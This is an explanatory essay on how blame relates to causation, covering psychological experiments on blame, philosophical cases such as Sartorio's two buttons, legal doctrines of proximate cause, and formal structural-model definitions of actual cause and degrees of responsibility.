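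This is a striking change from Knobe's 82 per cent, but the two questions are different. Someone who thinks "knowingly" fits best may still think "intentionally" is true, just as someone who calls a coat navy may agree that it is blue. *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?* (Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul, 2016) found that the standard question did not exaggerate how intentional participants thought the side effect was. In two further studies, participants' moral evaluations still helped to explain why they judged good and bad side effects differently, even after the analysis allowed for non-moral factors such as the agent's beliefs and desires. The analysis measured those evaluations without manipulating them, so it can't establish which judgement came first.

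Goulette (2023), in *La rationalité des jugements causaux*, reports evidence against the ambiguity explanation for causal judgements. Two studies gave 407 participants information to guide how they interpreted the causal question. If people had been answering a question about accountability instead, this should have removed the effect of the agent's moral character. It didn't, and Goulette concludes that the effect is more likely a bias. The guidance may not have been strong enough, though. Goulette's earlier studies, with 1,081 participants, also found that the effect depended unexpectedly on whether people named a cause in their own words or rated the agent, so the wording of the question seems to matter in some way.

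### What a bad motive may reveal

Malle and colleagues think Alicke's students may have been reasoning sensibly about John. A man rushing to hide cocaine has more to lose than a man rushing to hide a present, so he may drive faster and pay less attention to the road. That would be a reason to see his driving as a larger cause of the crash. The difference in speed doesn't fit the story very well, since John drives at about 40 miles an hour in both versions, but he could still have been more distracted. Alicke didn't measure what the students assumed about this.

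The same problem affects a 2009 attempt by Alicke and Ethan Zell to isolate the effect of dislike. They described a man's character through events that had nothing to do with the later harm. The likeable man helps a friend and volunteers at a homeless shelter, while the dislikeable one is rude to a policeman and invents an excuse to miss work. Each then mistakes a brother comforting his sister for an attacker, fights him and accidentally punches the sister. Participants blamed the dislikeable man more. Malle and colleagues reply that a kind man is more likely to have made an honest mistake and to have meant well. That inference is reasonable, but a similar defence could be made for almost any unpleasant trait, so it needs a test that could prove it wrong.

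Malle and colleagues propose a way to test whether a desire to blame is at work. If it is, bad character should push every judgement in the same direction. If people use character as evidence, a trait should affect only the judgement it is relevant to. Physical strength might affect judgements of cause, for example, and a caring nature judgements of motive. They find a hint of the second pattern in research by Janice Nadler and Mary-Hunter McDonnell about Sam Norton, whose shed full of oxygen tanks explodes and kills a teenager. People blamed Norton more if he was a coach giving oxygen to his players illegally, and less if he was caring for a sick daughter, than if he delivered medical equipment. Character affected what people inferred about the agent's state of mind in this research, but not their judgements of causation.

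Malle and colleagues also argue that a desire to blame can't explain why the devoted father got less blame than the businessman. Alicke can answer that admiration creates a desire to excuse, just as dislike creates a desire to blame. The result about causation is a bigger problem for him.

Murray, O'Neill and colleagues, in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, tested whether character affects blame even when participants already know what the agent intended. In their first study, 151 people read that Jim took his roommate's ice cream or spoiled a television show for him, and were told whether he did it on purpose. After rating his blame, they learned about his character and could revise the rating by up to three points either way. On average, they raised it by 1.76 points if he had a vice such as dishonesty and lowered it by 0.52 points if he had the corresponding virtue. Judgements of intentionality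 didn't explain the change.

This is evidence against the view that character matters only as a clue to mental states. In a second study, relevant traits shifted blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction, while irrelevant ones, such as poor hygiene, had no reliable effect. Participants found the irrelevant vices just as undesirable, so a general dislike of Jim doesn't explain the results either. Murray and colleagues conclude that people blame someone more when the wrong expresses a relevant flaw in their character. Such a process can raise blame for a harm without changing who seems to have caused it.

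### Revising a first judgement

If people want to blame someone, they should readily raise a low blame rating after learning something bad about that person, but be reluctant to lower a high rating after learning something good. Monroe and Malle tested this prediction with the same method as in their broken-arm experiments, where participants rated blame, learned a new fact and could then revise the rating.

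In the four experiments that Malle and colleagues describe, participants revised their ratings up and down by about the same amount. Their revised ratings also matched those of a control group that had received all the information at once, so the first judgement didn't limit the later one. In the fifth of six similar experiments that Monroe and Malle published in 2019, people's revisions were still symmetrical when they had to do a second mental task at the same time. That counts against the idea that people are biased by default and need effort to correct themselves.

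In the sixth experiment, partisans reduced their blame less for political opponents than for their own side. Monroe and Malle attribute this to weaker social pressure to justify blame when the target belongs to another group. Alicke would also predict this result. Participants in the earlier experiments mostly judged strangers they had no reason to dislike, so those experiments may show only that people are fair when they have nothing against the person. The neighbour who has hated Ada for years is more like the partisans than like those participants.

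More basically, these experiments don't test whether a desire to blame makes people exaggerate someone's causal role. The new facts concerned intentions, reasons and prevention, and the agent had caused the harm in every case. The experiments are still good evidence that people can revise blame fairly.

### What is left of "cause first"

Even a strong desire to blame would not undermine the conceptual sense of "precondition", in which blaming Ada for the flood implies believing that she had a part in causing it. If anything, Alicke's theory depends on such a rule. A neighbour who exaggerates Ada's part to justify blaming her must think that blame requires her to have had one, since otherwise he would have no need to exaggerate. The desire would not undermine the normative sense either, because a bias in how people judge causes can't show that people who caused nothing deserve blame.

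The evidence counts against the processing sense, at least in its strict form, because people don't settle the cause before they consider everything else. They can judge someone to be more of a cause because that person broke a rule, knew about a danger or had a bad motive, and at least some of these effects don't require a desire to blame.

A weaker version of the processing claim could still be true. People may first judge roughly whether someone had any part in the harm, and let moral considerations influence only how large that part seems. John hits the other car in every version of Alicke's story and Professor Smith does take a pen, so participants in these experiments never had to decide whether the agent was involved at all. Goulette's results fit this version well, because bad motives had an effect only if there was a real causal link. But participants gave all these ratings after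 reading the whole story, so the ratings can't show whether the rough judgement comes before any hostility towards the suspect.

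## Can someone deserve blame for a harm they did not cause?

Experiments can't settle whether a person has to cause a harm to deserve blame for it. Philosophers usually discuss the question in terms of moral responsibility, which here means deserving blame.

Julia Driver defended the causal requirement in 2008. According to Miller's (2009) review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 2*, Driver holds that anyone morally responsible for an event caused it by doing something or failing to do something. People are not morally responsible for everything they cause, because they could not have foreseen many of the effects. Driver also exempts from the requirement some oddities known as Cambridge changes. For example, if Ada kills a man, his wife becomes a widow, but her becoming a widow is arguably not a further effect of his death.

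### The argument for the thesis

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, rejects the thesis but explains why it is so appealing. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People can be responsible for an event in the outside world only if something connects them to it.
2. Only their actions and omissions can connect them to it.
3. Actions and omissions connect people to such events only by causing them.
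4. So people are responsible for an event in the outside world only if an action or omission of theirs caused it.

Restricting the thesis to the outside world prevents a regress. If Ada had to cause everything she was responsible for, she would be responsible for opening the valve only if an earlier act of hers had caused her to open it. She would have to be responsible for that act too, and so on without end. The thesis therefore covers outcomes such as floods and deaths, but leaves open what makes people responsible for their own actions.

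Driver also had to consider evidence that moral judgements influence causal ones. In one of Knobe's stories, two employees log on to a computer at the same moment and it crashes. The company had forbidden one of them to log on at that time. The computer would have kept running if either had stayed off, but people tend to say that the employee who broke the rule caused the crash. If people identify causes partly by finding fault, it may be circular to say that fault requires causation. Driver suggested that people were responding to the login's abnormality rather than its wrongness. Knobe and Fraser replied in the same volume with a new survey that gave this suggestion little support.

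Their reply doesn't weaken the thesis much. Both logins were but-for causes of the crash, so both employees meet Driver's condition, whichever one people prefer to call the cause.

### Failed attempts

Suppose a woman and a sniper fire at her enemy at the same time, and only the sniper's bullet hits him. Sartorio uses this case to show the appeal of the thesis that being responsible for an outcome requires causing it. The woman deserves blame for trying to kill the man, but not for his death, which she didn't cause.

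Unlike the older psychological theories that Cushman challenged, Driver's thesis doesn't make all blame depend on a harmful result. Under her thesis, the woman can deserve severe blame, but not for the death. The thesis also doesn't settle whether Ada deserves blame for merely wishing that the cellar would flood, since a wish is not an outcome in the outside world.

An attempt can also change how a harm happens without causing it. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, describe Suzy, who wants a runaway trolley to kill five people. She believes they are on the left-hand track and flips a switch to send the trolley that way. The two tracks rejoin before they reach the five people, so the five would have died whatever she did. A chain of events connects her flipping the switch to their deaths, but Gunnemyr and Touborg conclude that she didn't cause the deaths, because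 she made no difference to whether the five would die. She may still deserve blame for intending to kill them.

### Letting a harm happen

John is walking along a beach when he sees a child struggling in the water. He knows he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. If the child drowns, most people would blame him for the death and not just for his laziness. On a strict process theory of causation, though, John does not cause the death, because no force passes from him to the child.

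Gunnemyr and Touborg object that this standard would exclude shootings too. Pulling a trigger removes an obstacle that was holding the bullet back, so the physical process between the finger and the wound has a gap. Anyone who counts the gunman as a cause has to allow causation through absences, and then John can be a cause as well. The philosopher Phil Dowe denies that omissions are causes, but according to Sartorio, even he thinks that responsibility requires either causation or a substitute he calls "quasi-causation". The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call John's connection to the death.

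It is harder to explain why Ben's failure to clear the drain counts when a passer-by's doesn't. Gunnemyr and Touborg address this by comparing what happened only with relevant alternatives. When we ask who deserves blame, these include each person involved caring as much as they were required to. Ben was on duty, so his clearing the drain is a relevant alternative, while a passer-by's clearing it normally isn't.

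This gives sensible answers, but it makes the causal judgement depend partly on what people were required to do. So for omissions, it may be impossible to settle causation completely before considering obligation, as a strict reading of the Path Model requires.

Now suppose that, unknown to John, sharks near the beach would have stopped any rescue. This case comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Most philosophers who discuss it think John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for the child's death.

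### Parents, pet owners and commanders

Joel Feinberg, whom Blomberg quotes, insisted that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt." Yet people blame parents for what their children do and owners for what their dogs do. They can usually point to something the parent or owner did or neglected to do. If a father leaves a three-year-old alone beside the valve and she floods the cellar, he deserves blame for the flood because he failed to prevent it. His failure caused the flood in the weaker sense that John's case involves.

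If a dog breaks a sturdy chain and bites a visitor, the owner may have to pay the medical bill and ought to apologise. But if the owner took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to say what they should be blamed for.

A commander who orders a massacre causes it through other people, and a commander who ignores reports that troops are planning one fails to prevent it. If the commander hears about it only afterwards and punishes nobody, that inaction can't have caused the massacre. The commander is then to blame only for leaving it unpunished, unless earlier leniency had encouraged the troops.

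Blomberg argues that a person can be fully blameworthy for someone else's free and intentional act if he intentionally creates the conditions for it in a way that causes it, even without threats or deception. This is compatible with Feinberg's principle because someone who instigates a killing deserves blame for his own intentions, not the killer's. More than one person can be fully blameworthy for the same act, so blaming a hired gunman more need not mean blaming the man who hired him less. This is a reason for caution about experiments in which participants have to divide 100 points of blame between the two.

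### Two buttons

Overdetermined harms, such as the flood from Ada's and Cleo's tanks, would refute Driver's thesis only if every cause had to be a but-for cause. (Computer scientists have developed formal definitions on which both women are causes.)

Sartorio's counterexample is harder to deal with because nothing like the water from the tanks connects either person to the harm. In the first version, Ben and Dora work in separate rooms of a chemical plant, where a leak will cause an explosion unless they each press a button at the same moment. They know what to do and have no time to contact each other, but each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In the second version, Dora's room is empty and a machine is supposed to press her button, but the button jams. Ben decides to keep reading, as before.

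Sartorio's argument, with Ben in the main role, is as follows:

1. Ben is responsible for the explosion when both he and Dora go on reading.
2. His failure to press his button doesn't cause the explosion when the other button jams.
3. If it doesn't cause the explosion in that version, it doesn't cause it when Dora goes on reading either.
4. Nothing else that Ben does or fails to do causes the explosion.
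5. So Ben is responsible for the explosion without having caused it.

Sartorio supports the first premise by pointing out that if Dora's failure excused Ben, Ben's failure would also excuse Dora. Nobody would then be responsible for an explosion that happened only because two people behaved badly.

The second premise rests on the fact that pressing one button would have been useless. One objection is that Ben's failure was still a cause, because pressing his button would have worked if the other one hadn't jammed. By that reasoning, a surgeon's failure to operate on an inoperable tumour would also be a cause of the patient's death, since the operation would have worked on an easier tumour. Sartorio thinks this reasoning would eventually make every omission a cause of everything that followed it.

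Sartorio supports the third premise with an analogy in which two rocks hit a window together. Whether the first rock broke the window doesn't depend on whether a person or an automatic catapult threw the second. Likewise, Ben's causal role shouldn't depend on whether a person or a machine failed to press the other button.

If neither Ben's failure to press button A nor Dora's failure to press button B caused the explosion, something else about the buttons must have. Sartorio says the cause was their joint failure to press both buttons at once. This joint failure occurs exactly when at least one of them fails to press their button. In the circumstances, the plant explodes if and only if that happens.

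Ben's failure guarantees the cause without being a cause itself. This may seem strange, but Sartorio gives another example. A girl cries because she has just learned that her grandfather is mortal, not knowing that he died that same day. His death guarantees that he was mortal, but it doesn't cause her to cry.

Sartorio gives up step 3 of the argument for the entailment thesis and replaces the thesis with the claim that people are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it. Ben and Dora meet this condition because they share responsibility for their joint failure, which caused the explosion. The woman who fired and missed is still not responsible for her enemy's death, because she isn't responsible for anything that caused it.

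*A good cause* (Sartorio, 2023) shows that the problem also arises with positive actions. A runaway trolley is heading along a broken track, where it would derail before reaching a trapped man. One person who wants the man dead diverts it onto a side track that rejoins the main track between the break and the man. At the same time, another person with the same aim repairs the break. Either act alone would have caused the man's death, but when both are done, neither seems to cause it. The repair is irrelevant because the trolley never crosses the repaired section, and once the main track is whole, the diversion changes only the trolley's route. Still, it would be absurd if nobody were to blame for the death.

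### Replies to Sartorio

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, rejects the first premise. He holds that neither person is responsible for the harm in cases like that of the two buttons. Nobody would then deserve blame for the explosion, even though it resulted from human wrongdoing. Ben and Dora would still deserve severe blame for ignoring their buttons, which makes this conclusion less shocking. But it will not satisfy people who want to hold them responsible for the explosion itself.

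In *Responsibility without Causation, Luck, and Dying of Thirst*, Talbert questions the moral difference between human and natural interference. He discusses a puzzle that James McLaughlin published in 1925. In Sartorio's version, one man secretly replaces the water in a desert traveller's canteen with salt. A second man steals the canteen, thinking it contains water, and the traveller dies of thirst. Sartorio argues that neither man caused the death, because the thief took only salt, and the first man's swap can hardly matter when the canteen was miles away by the time the traveller needed it.

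Sartorio finds it plausible that the man who removed the water is still responsible, but that he probably wouldn't be if lightning had destroyed the canteen before the thief could steal it. Talbert can't see why a thief should make him responsible when lightning wouldn't. If Talbert is right, Ben should be responsible in both versions of the plant case or in neither. If Ben is responsible in both and caused neither explosion, the thesis is still false, so Talbert's doubt protects the thesis only if Ben is responsible in neither.

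The third premise is the weakest if Gunnemyr and Touborg are right about causation. On their account, a cause must belong to a chain of events leading to the harm, in which each stage is just sufficient for the next. It must also make the harm more secure, meaning that more would have had to be different for the harm not to happen.

When Dora goes on reading, Ben's indifference meets both conditions. Because of it, he doesn't press the button, which is enough for an explosion once the chemical has leaked. His indifference also makes the explosion more secure. As things are, the plant would survive only if both Ben and Dora cared more, but if Ben already cared enough, only Dora would have to change. So Ben is a cause of the explosion.

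When the button jams, whether Ben is a cause of the explosion depends on whether a working button counts as a relevant alternative. If it doesn't, the plant explodes in every relevant alternative, and Ben's indifference makes no difference. He can therefore be a cause in one version and not in the other, so the third premise fails.

Sartorio would reply that Ben's causal role then depends on who or what is in the next room, which the example of the rocks was meant to rule out. Gunnemyr and Touborg can answer that Dora was required to care about the explosion and a button wasn't, so only her failure automatically brings an alternative into consideration. As with omissions, the drawback is that a moral requirement affects what counts as a cause. People who accept that can keep Driver's thesis, while those who want to keep moral considerations out of causation have good reason to prefer Sartorio's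 principle.

### Members of a group

In an example from Gunnemyr and Touborg, Ann, Beth and Claire live by a lake and paint their boats with a hazardous paint. They know that the lake's ecosystem is close to collapse, but a safer paint costs more, and none of them cares enough to switch. The ecosystem collapses. It would have survived if at least two of them had switched, but not if only one had. Ann can say that her lack of care didn't matter, given that Beth and Claire didn't care either.

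Their two conditions explain why this is a poor defence. Any two of the boats are just enough to destroy the ecosystem, so Ann's carelessness belongs to a sufficient set of events. It also makes the collapse more secure, because preventing it would have required two people to act differently, rather than one if Ann had cared. She is therefore a cause of the collapse, though not a but-for cause.

Sartorio would instead hold Ann responsible for a collective failure that caused the collapse, and treats elections similarly. Suppose a bad candidate beats a good one by 30 votes to 20, while 50 people who prefer the good candidate stay at home. No single abstention decides the result, but the bad candidate wins partly because the abstainers didn't supply the 11 extra votes the good one needed. If each abstainer shares responsibility for that shortfall, each shares responsibility for the result.

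Larger groups make both approaches harder to accept. Braham and van Hees discuss people who drive a large car for pleasure. Such drives collectively add to climate change, but philosophers Baylor Johnson and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong deny that the individual drivers are morally responsible for it. Each driver may well be a tiny cause of the warming. If the drivers deserve little blame, it could be because each contributes so little, which is consistent with the view that blame requires causation.

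In the volume with Driver's chapter, John Deigh offers a criminal case as a counterexample. Several youths stand watch while others fatally beat a pizza deliveryman, and the law also holds the lookouts criminally responsible for his death. A lookout can contribute by making the attackers feel safe enough to go on. If he had no effect, he looks more like the woman who missed her enemy, and deserves blame for joining the attack. A court may still have good reasons to convict him of the more serious crime, such as deterring people from joining gangs, even if he doesn't deserve blame for the death.

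*Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) defends the view that even members of a group are responsible for an event only if they were causally involved in it. Holding someone responsible for an event assumes that their actions and intentions help to explain why it happened. Without that assumption, the paper argues, it is hard to see what important purpose holding people responsible would serve.

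### When the agent had no alternative

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza, in *The Inevitable*, describe Sam, who decides to kill the mayor. Jack has secretly implanted a device in Sam's brain that would make him do it if he showed signs of changing his mind. Sam never wavers, so the device does nothing. He seems just as blameworthy as he would be without it.

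If the example works, it shows that someone can deserve blame for an unavoidable harm. It doesn't show that causation is unnecessary for blame, because Sam's decision was the actual cause of the mayor's death. The decision was not a but-for cause, since the mayor would have died anyway.

John could not have saved the child in the sharks case, and Sam could not have avoided killing the mayor, but only Sam seems responsible for a death. Causation can explain this difference, whereas avoidability can't. Sartorio (2018) therefore argues that what actually caused an outcome grounds responsibility more directly than what the agent was able to do.

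In the Path Model, observers ask whether an agent could have prevented a harm only if they think the harm was unintentional. Sam's killing was intentional, so this is less of a problem for the model than it may appear.

David Widerker and Robert Kane argue that Frankfurt's examples beg the question. Jack needs some sign of what Sam is about to decide. If the sign guarantees Sam's decision, then earlier events determine it, and people who think that determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that he is to blame. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Sam could still have decided differently. This is a serious objection to Frankfurt's conclusion about alternatives, but it gives no reason to doubt that responsibility requires causation.

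### Moral luck

Ada and Cleo ignore the same red tag on different days, but only Ada causes a flood. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel drew attention to the general problem behind such cases in essays published in 1976. People seem to deserve blame only for what they control, and neither woman controlled whether the drain was clear. If so, causing the flood seems to add nothing to the blame Ada deserves.

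Nagel saw that the principle of control applies to more than outcomes. People don't choose their temperament, their upbringing or the moral tests they face. Someone who became a Nazi officer might have led a harmless life if he had moved abroad for work in 1929. If every kind of luck reduced blame, hardly anyone would deserve blame.

Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what people are blameworthy for from how blameworthy they are. If two people act alike but only one causes harm, that person is blameworthy for more things, but to the same degree. On this view, people must cause an outcome to be blameworthy for it, but causing it does not make them more blameworthy overall. The view fits experiments in which most people who saw a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side blamed them equally. The drawback is that a murderer deserves no more blame than someone whose bullet happened to miss, although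 most legal systems punish murder more severely than attempted murder.

A more radical answer is that people deserve blame only for their choices, never for outcomes. Driver's thesis would then be true but trivial, because nobody would be responsible for any event in the outside world. At the other extreme, some philosophers reject the principle of control and accept that luck can make one person more blameworthy than another.

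Susan Wolf takes a middle position. She thinks that observers should blame equally careless drivers equally, even if only one of them kills a pedestrian, but that the unlucky driver should feel worse than the lucky one and accept a special connection with the death. Adams (2014) likewise argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that being at fault is only one way of becoming responsible for a bad outcome. A driver who kills a child without being careless may owe the family something that a bystander doesn't. It would be strange to call this blame, though, so such cases are better evidence about what people owe to those they harm than about blame.

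### How the law treats causation

The but-for test mostly settles factual cause, but the law also requires a proximate, or legal, cause, and other people's actions matter more there. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person normally breaks the causal connection. Suppose Ada carelessly leaves the yard unlocked, and a vandal who knows about the blocked drain opens the valve to flood the cellar. Her carelessness is still a but-for cause, but Hart and Honoré would usually treat the vandal's act as the cause of the flood. The principle has exceptions, for example if Ada's job was to keep vandals out. It also helps to explain why Anglo-American criminal law has separate complicity rules for people who order killings, since on this principle the gunman, who acts freely, is the only one who causes the death.

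Courts sometimes have to look for an earlier act for which a person can be held responsible. Katz, in *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime*, discusses Decina, a driver who knew he was subject to seizures. He had one at the wheel and killed someone. His movements during the seizure were not voluntary acts, but starting to drive was voluntary and reckless, and it caused the death.

Civil courts occasionally hold someone liable without proof that they caused the harm. In *Causation and Liability*, Fischer and Ennis consider *Summers v. Tice*, a Californian case in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. In 1948 the state's supreme court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he hadn't caused the injury. So one of them probably had to pay for an injury he didn't cause. The ruling settles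 who should pay when nobody can prove who caused the injury. Both hunters deserved blame for firing carelessly, but the ruling doesn't imply that both deserved blame for the injury.

Liability can also exist without fault. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable although he had not been careless himself. Employers must likewise pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. These rules are a sensible way to distribute costs, since whoever profits from a risky activity can insure against the losses. But they are poor guides to blame, because a person can owe compensation without having done anything blameworthy.

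*No Such Thing as Accident* argues that finding someone causally responsible for a harm already means finding them morally responsible, even without fault in the traditional sense. This challenges the usual legal picture, in which courts first identify the causes of a harm and then decide which of them carry moral responsibility. If moral responsibility means deserving blame, the paper's claim is hard to believe in Ada's case when the blockage is hidden underground.

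## How can a machine represent who caused what?

To determine who caused an outcome, a program needs a rule it can apply to any set of facts. Most of the rules that computer scientists have proposed use structural causal models, which Judea Pearl pioneered. These models use equations to describe how variables depend on each other, so a program can work out what would have happened if some fact had been different. In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Pearl used these models to define an actual cause. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, call the Halpern-Pearl definition perhaps the most prominent one in current use.

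### The flood in equations

A model of the original flood needs three variables. A is 1 if Ada opens the valve and 0 if she doesn't. B is 1 if Ben leaves the drain blocked and 0 if he clears it. F is 1 if the cellar floods and 0 if it stays dry. One equation connects them, in which ∧ means "and":

F = A ∧ B

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) separates variables like these from background variables, whose values come from outside the model. Whatever made Ada rinse the tank that day belongs to the background. A complete setting of the background variables is called a context, written u, and it fixes the values of all the other variables. Background facts can't be causes in the model, so oxygen is not a cause of a forest fire if the modeller leaves it in the background.

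The equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. If the fire brigade pumps water into the cellar, F becomes 1, but that doesn't open Ada's valve. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the program carries out an intervention, fixing a variable at a chosen value and recalculating whatever depends on it. In the actual context, A and B are both 1. The intervention A ← 0 shuts the valve and makes F = 0, while B ← 0 clears the drain and also makes F = 0. Ada's act and Ben's omission are therefore both but-for causes.

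Halpern defines causes using equations that are already causal, but he argues that this isn't circular because the equations describe the effects of interventions, not what caused a particular event. For example, two people can agree about what every valve and drain would do and still disagree about who caused Tuesday's flood.

They might disagree when Ada and Cleo both open valves and each tank alone holds enough water to flood the cellar. If C is 1 when Cleo opens her valve, and the blocked drain is part of the background, the equation is F = A ∨ C, where ∨ means "or". Neither A ← 0 nor C ← 0 alone changes F, so the but-for test finds no cause.

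### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl revised their definition in 2005, after critics found counterexamples. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. The simplified version keeps the but-for test but allows the analyst to freeze some other facts as they actually were. In a model M and context u, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

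- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The suspected cause and the outcome both really happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and some alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. Changing the suspected cause while holding W at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
- AC3: X is minimal. If X contains several variables, no smaller group of them meets AC1 and AC2.

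The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in that model and context, and ¬ means "not". When W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause on this definition. AC3 removes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, Ada's opening the valve and her sneezing would together count as a cause of the flood.

With the two valves, A = 1 fails AC2 on its own because the only other fact to freeze is Cleo's open valve, and with that valve open the cellar floods whatever Ada does. C = 1 fails for the same reason. A = 1 and C = 1 together pass, because shutting both valves keeps the cellar dry, and the pair is minimal because neither act passes alone. The two acts together are therefore the cause of the flood, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern comments that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this sense.

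The 2001 and 2005 versions count each woman's act as a cause by itself, because they let the analyst imagine Cleo's valve shut even though it was open. Allowing this required complicated restrictions, and those in the 2001 version were too weak. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man never fires, and a third man shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of the death.

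A standard example for the frozen facts has two children, Suzy and Billy, and a bottle. Suzy throws a rock and breaks it. Billy is waiting as a backup and would have thrown if she hadn't. With ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's and BS for the bottle shattering, the equations are:

BT = ¬ST
BS = ST ∨ BT

If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy would have, and the bottle would still have broken. But Billy didn't throw, so AC2 allows the analyst to hold BT at its actual value of 0. In that case, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's waiting is not a cause, because once Suzy has thrown, the bottle breaks whatever he does.

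The same equations fit the case of Sam, who decided to kill the mayor, with Jack's implanted device as a backup. Beckers (2023) analyses a similar case in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* and finds nothing mysterious in its causal structure.

If both children throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, a model with only the two throws and the bottle can't distinguish Suzy from Billy, because it has the same form as the model of the two valves. Halpern therefore adds a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact. Holding facts fixed never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw in this way. Lawyers establish whose bullet killed someone in much the same way, with evidence such as which side of the body it entered.

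### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a rival test, called NESS for "necessary element of a sufficient set", that gives a simpler answer for the two valves. Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s from the work of Hart and Honoré. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that act. Opening Ada's valve was sufficient for the flood by itself, so the set can consist of that act alone, and removing the act leaves the set empty. Her act is therefore a cause, and so is Cleo's.

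Halpern objects that Wright never defined "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for Pamela's death, which would make the poisoning a cause of it. Wright answers that they are sufficient only if Pamela is alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that this condition adds nothing, because Pamela dies whether or not she is alive at that point.

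*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) supplies the missing definition of sufficiency using structural equations. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's own equation produces it from those facts, whatever values the other variables take. A NESS cause must connect to the outcome through a chain of steps that each pass this test. If the model has a variable for the poison taking effect, Claire's chain fails the test at that step.

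Beckers applies the test to two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. The equation is V = A₁ ∨ A₂, as for the valves, so each shot is a cause. On Halpern's definition, each shot is only part of a cause. This difference is mostly about terms, since Beckers treats parts as causes when comparing the two definitions.

Causal chains create another problem for NESS. Suppose the first assassin is faster, so that if he fires, the victim collapses and the second bullet misses. In fact, he doesn't fire, and the second assassin kills the victim. Because the first assassin doesn't fire, there is no first bullet. The absence of that bullet is a necessary part of what lets the second one hit, and the second one kills the victim. Each link in this chain passes the NESS test, so NESS counts the first assassin's failure to shoot as a cause of the death.

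Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition and calls the result CNESS. An act is a CNESS cause if it leads to the outcome along some path of variables, and some alternative act would not have led to the same outcome along that path or any part of it. If the first assassin had fired, the victim would have died by a shorter path, from his shot to his bullet to the death. Every variable on that shorter path is also on the longer path from his restraint to the death, so his restraint is not a cause.

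CNESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition differ on the case of an obedient gang, which Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been enough. Without the leader nobody would have fired, so he is a but-for cause. A follower's shot fails AC2, because the leader's shot kills the victim anyway. The two shots together fail AC3, because the leader's act passes alone. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, then, the leader is a cause and his followers are not even parts of one, whereas under CNESS every shot is a cause.

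CNESS is closer to ordinary judgement here. In the hired-gun studies, participants rated the man who carried out an attack as more of a cause than the man who ordered it. Halpern could reply by adding separate variables for death from the leader's shot alone, from the followers' shots alone and from both. Freezing the first two at 0 would make the followers' shots causes as well. But a modeller would probably add those variables only after noticing that the original answer was wrong.

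Beckers's other counterexample changes the loaded-gun case so that the third man shoots only because the second didn't. Under Halpern's definition, loading the unused gun is then part of a cause of the death. The table compares the verdicts.

| Suspected cause | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl (2015) | NESS | CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's opening the valve when the drain is blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
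| Ada's opening one of two valves, either sufficient | No | Part of a cause | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy's throw, with Billy as backup | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The faster assassin's failure to shoot | No | No | Yes | No |
| A gang member's shot | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loading the unused gun, in Beckers's version | No | Part of a cause | No | No |

Beckers chose the last three cases to argue for CNESS, so its good record on them is no surprise. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove that a definition of actual cause is correct, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful.

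### Degrees of responsibility and blame

These definitions all give yes-or-no answers, but a voter in a landslide seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a close election. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. An act that is not a cause gets 0. Psychologists use the same formula for pivotality.

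If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, changing any one of the six winning votes would change the result, so k = 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Ada and Cleo each get 1/2 for the flood from two valves, and Ada and Ben each get 1 for the flood that needed both of them. The degrees needn't add up to 1, because they are not shares.

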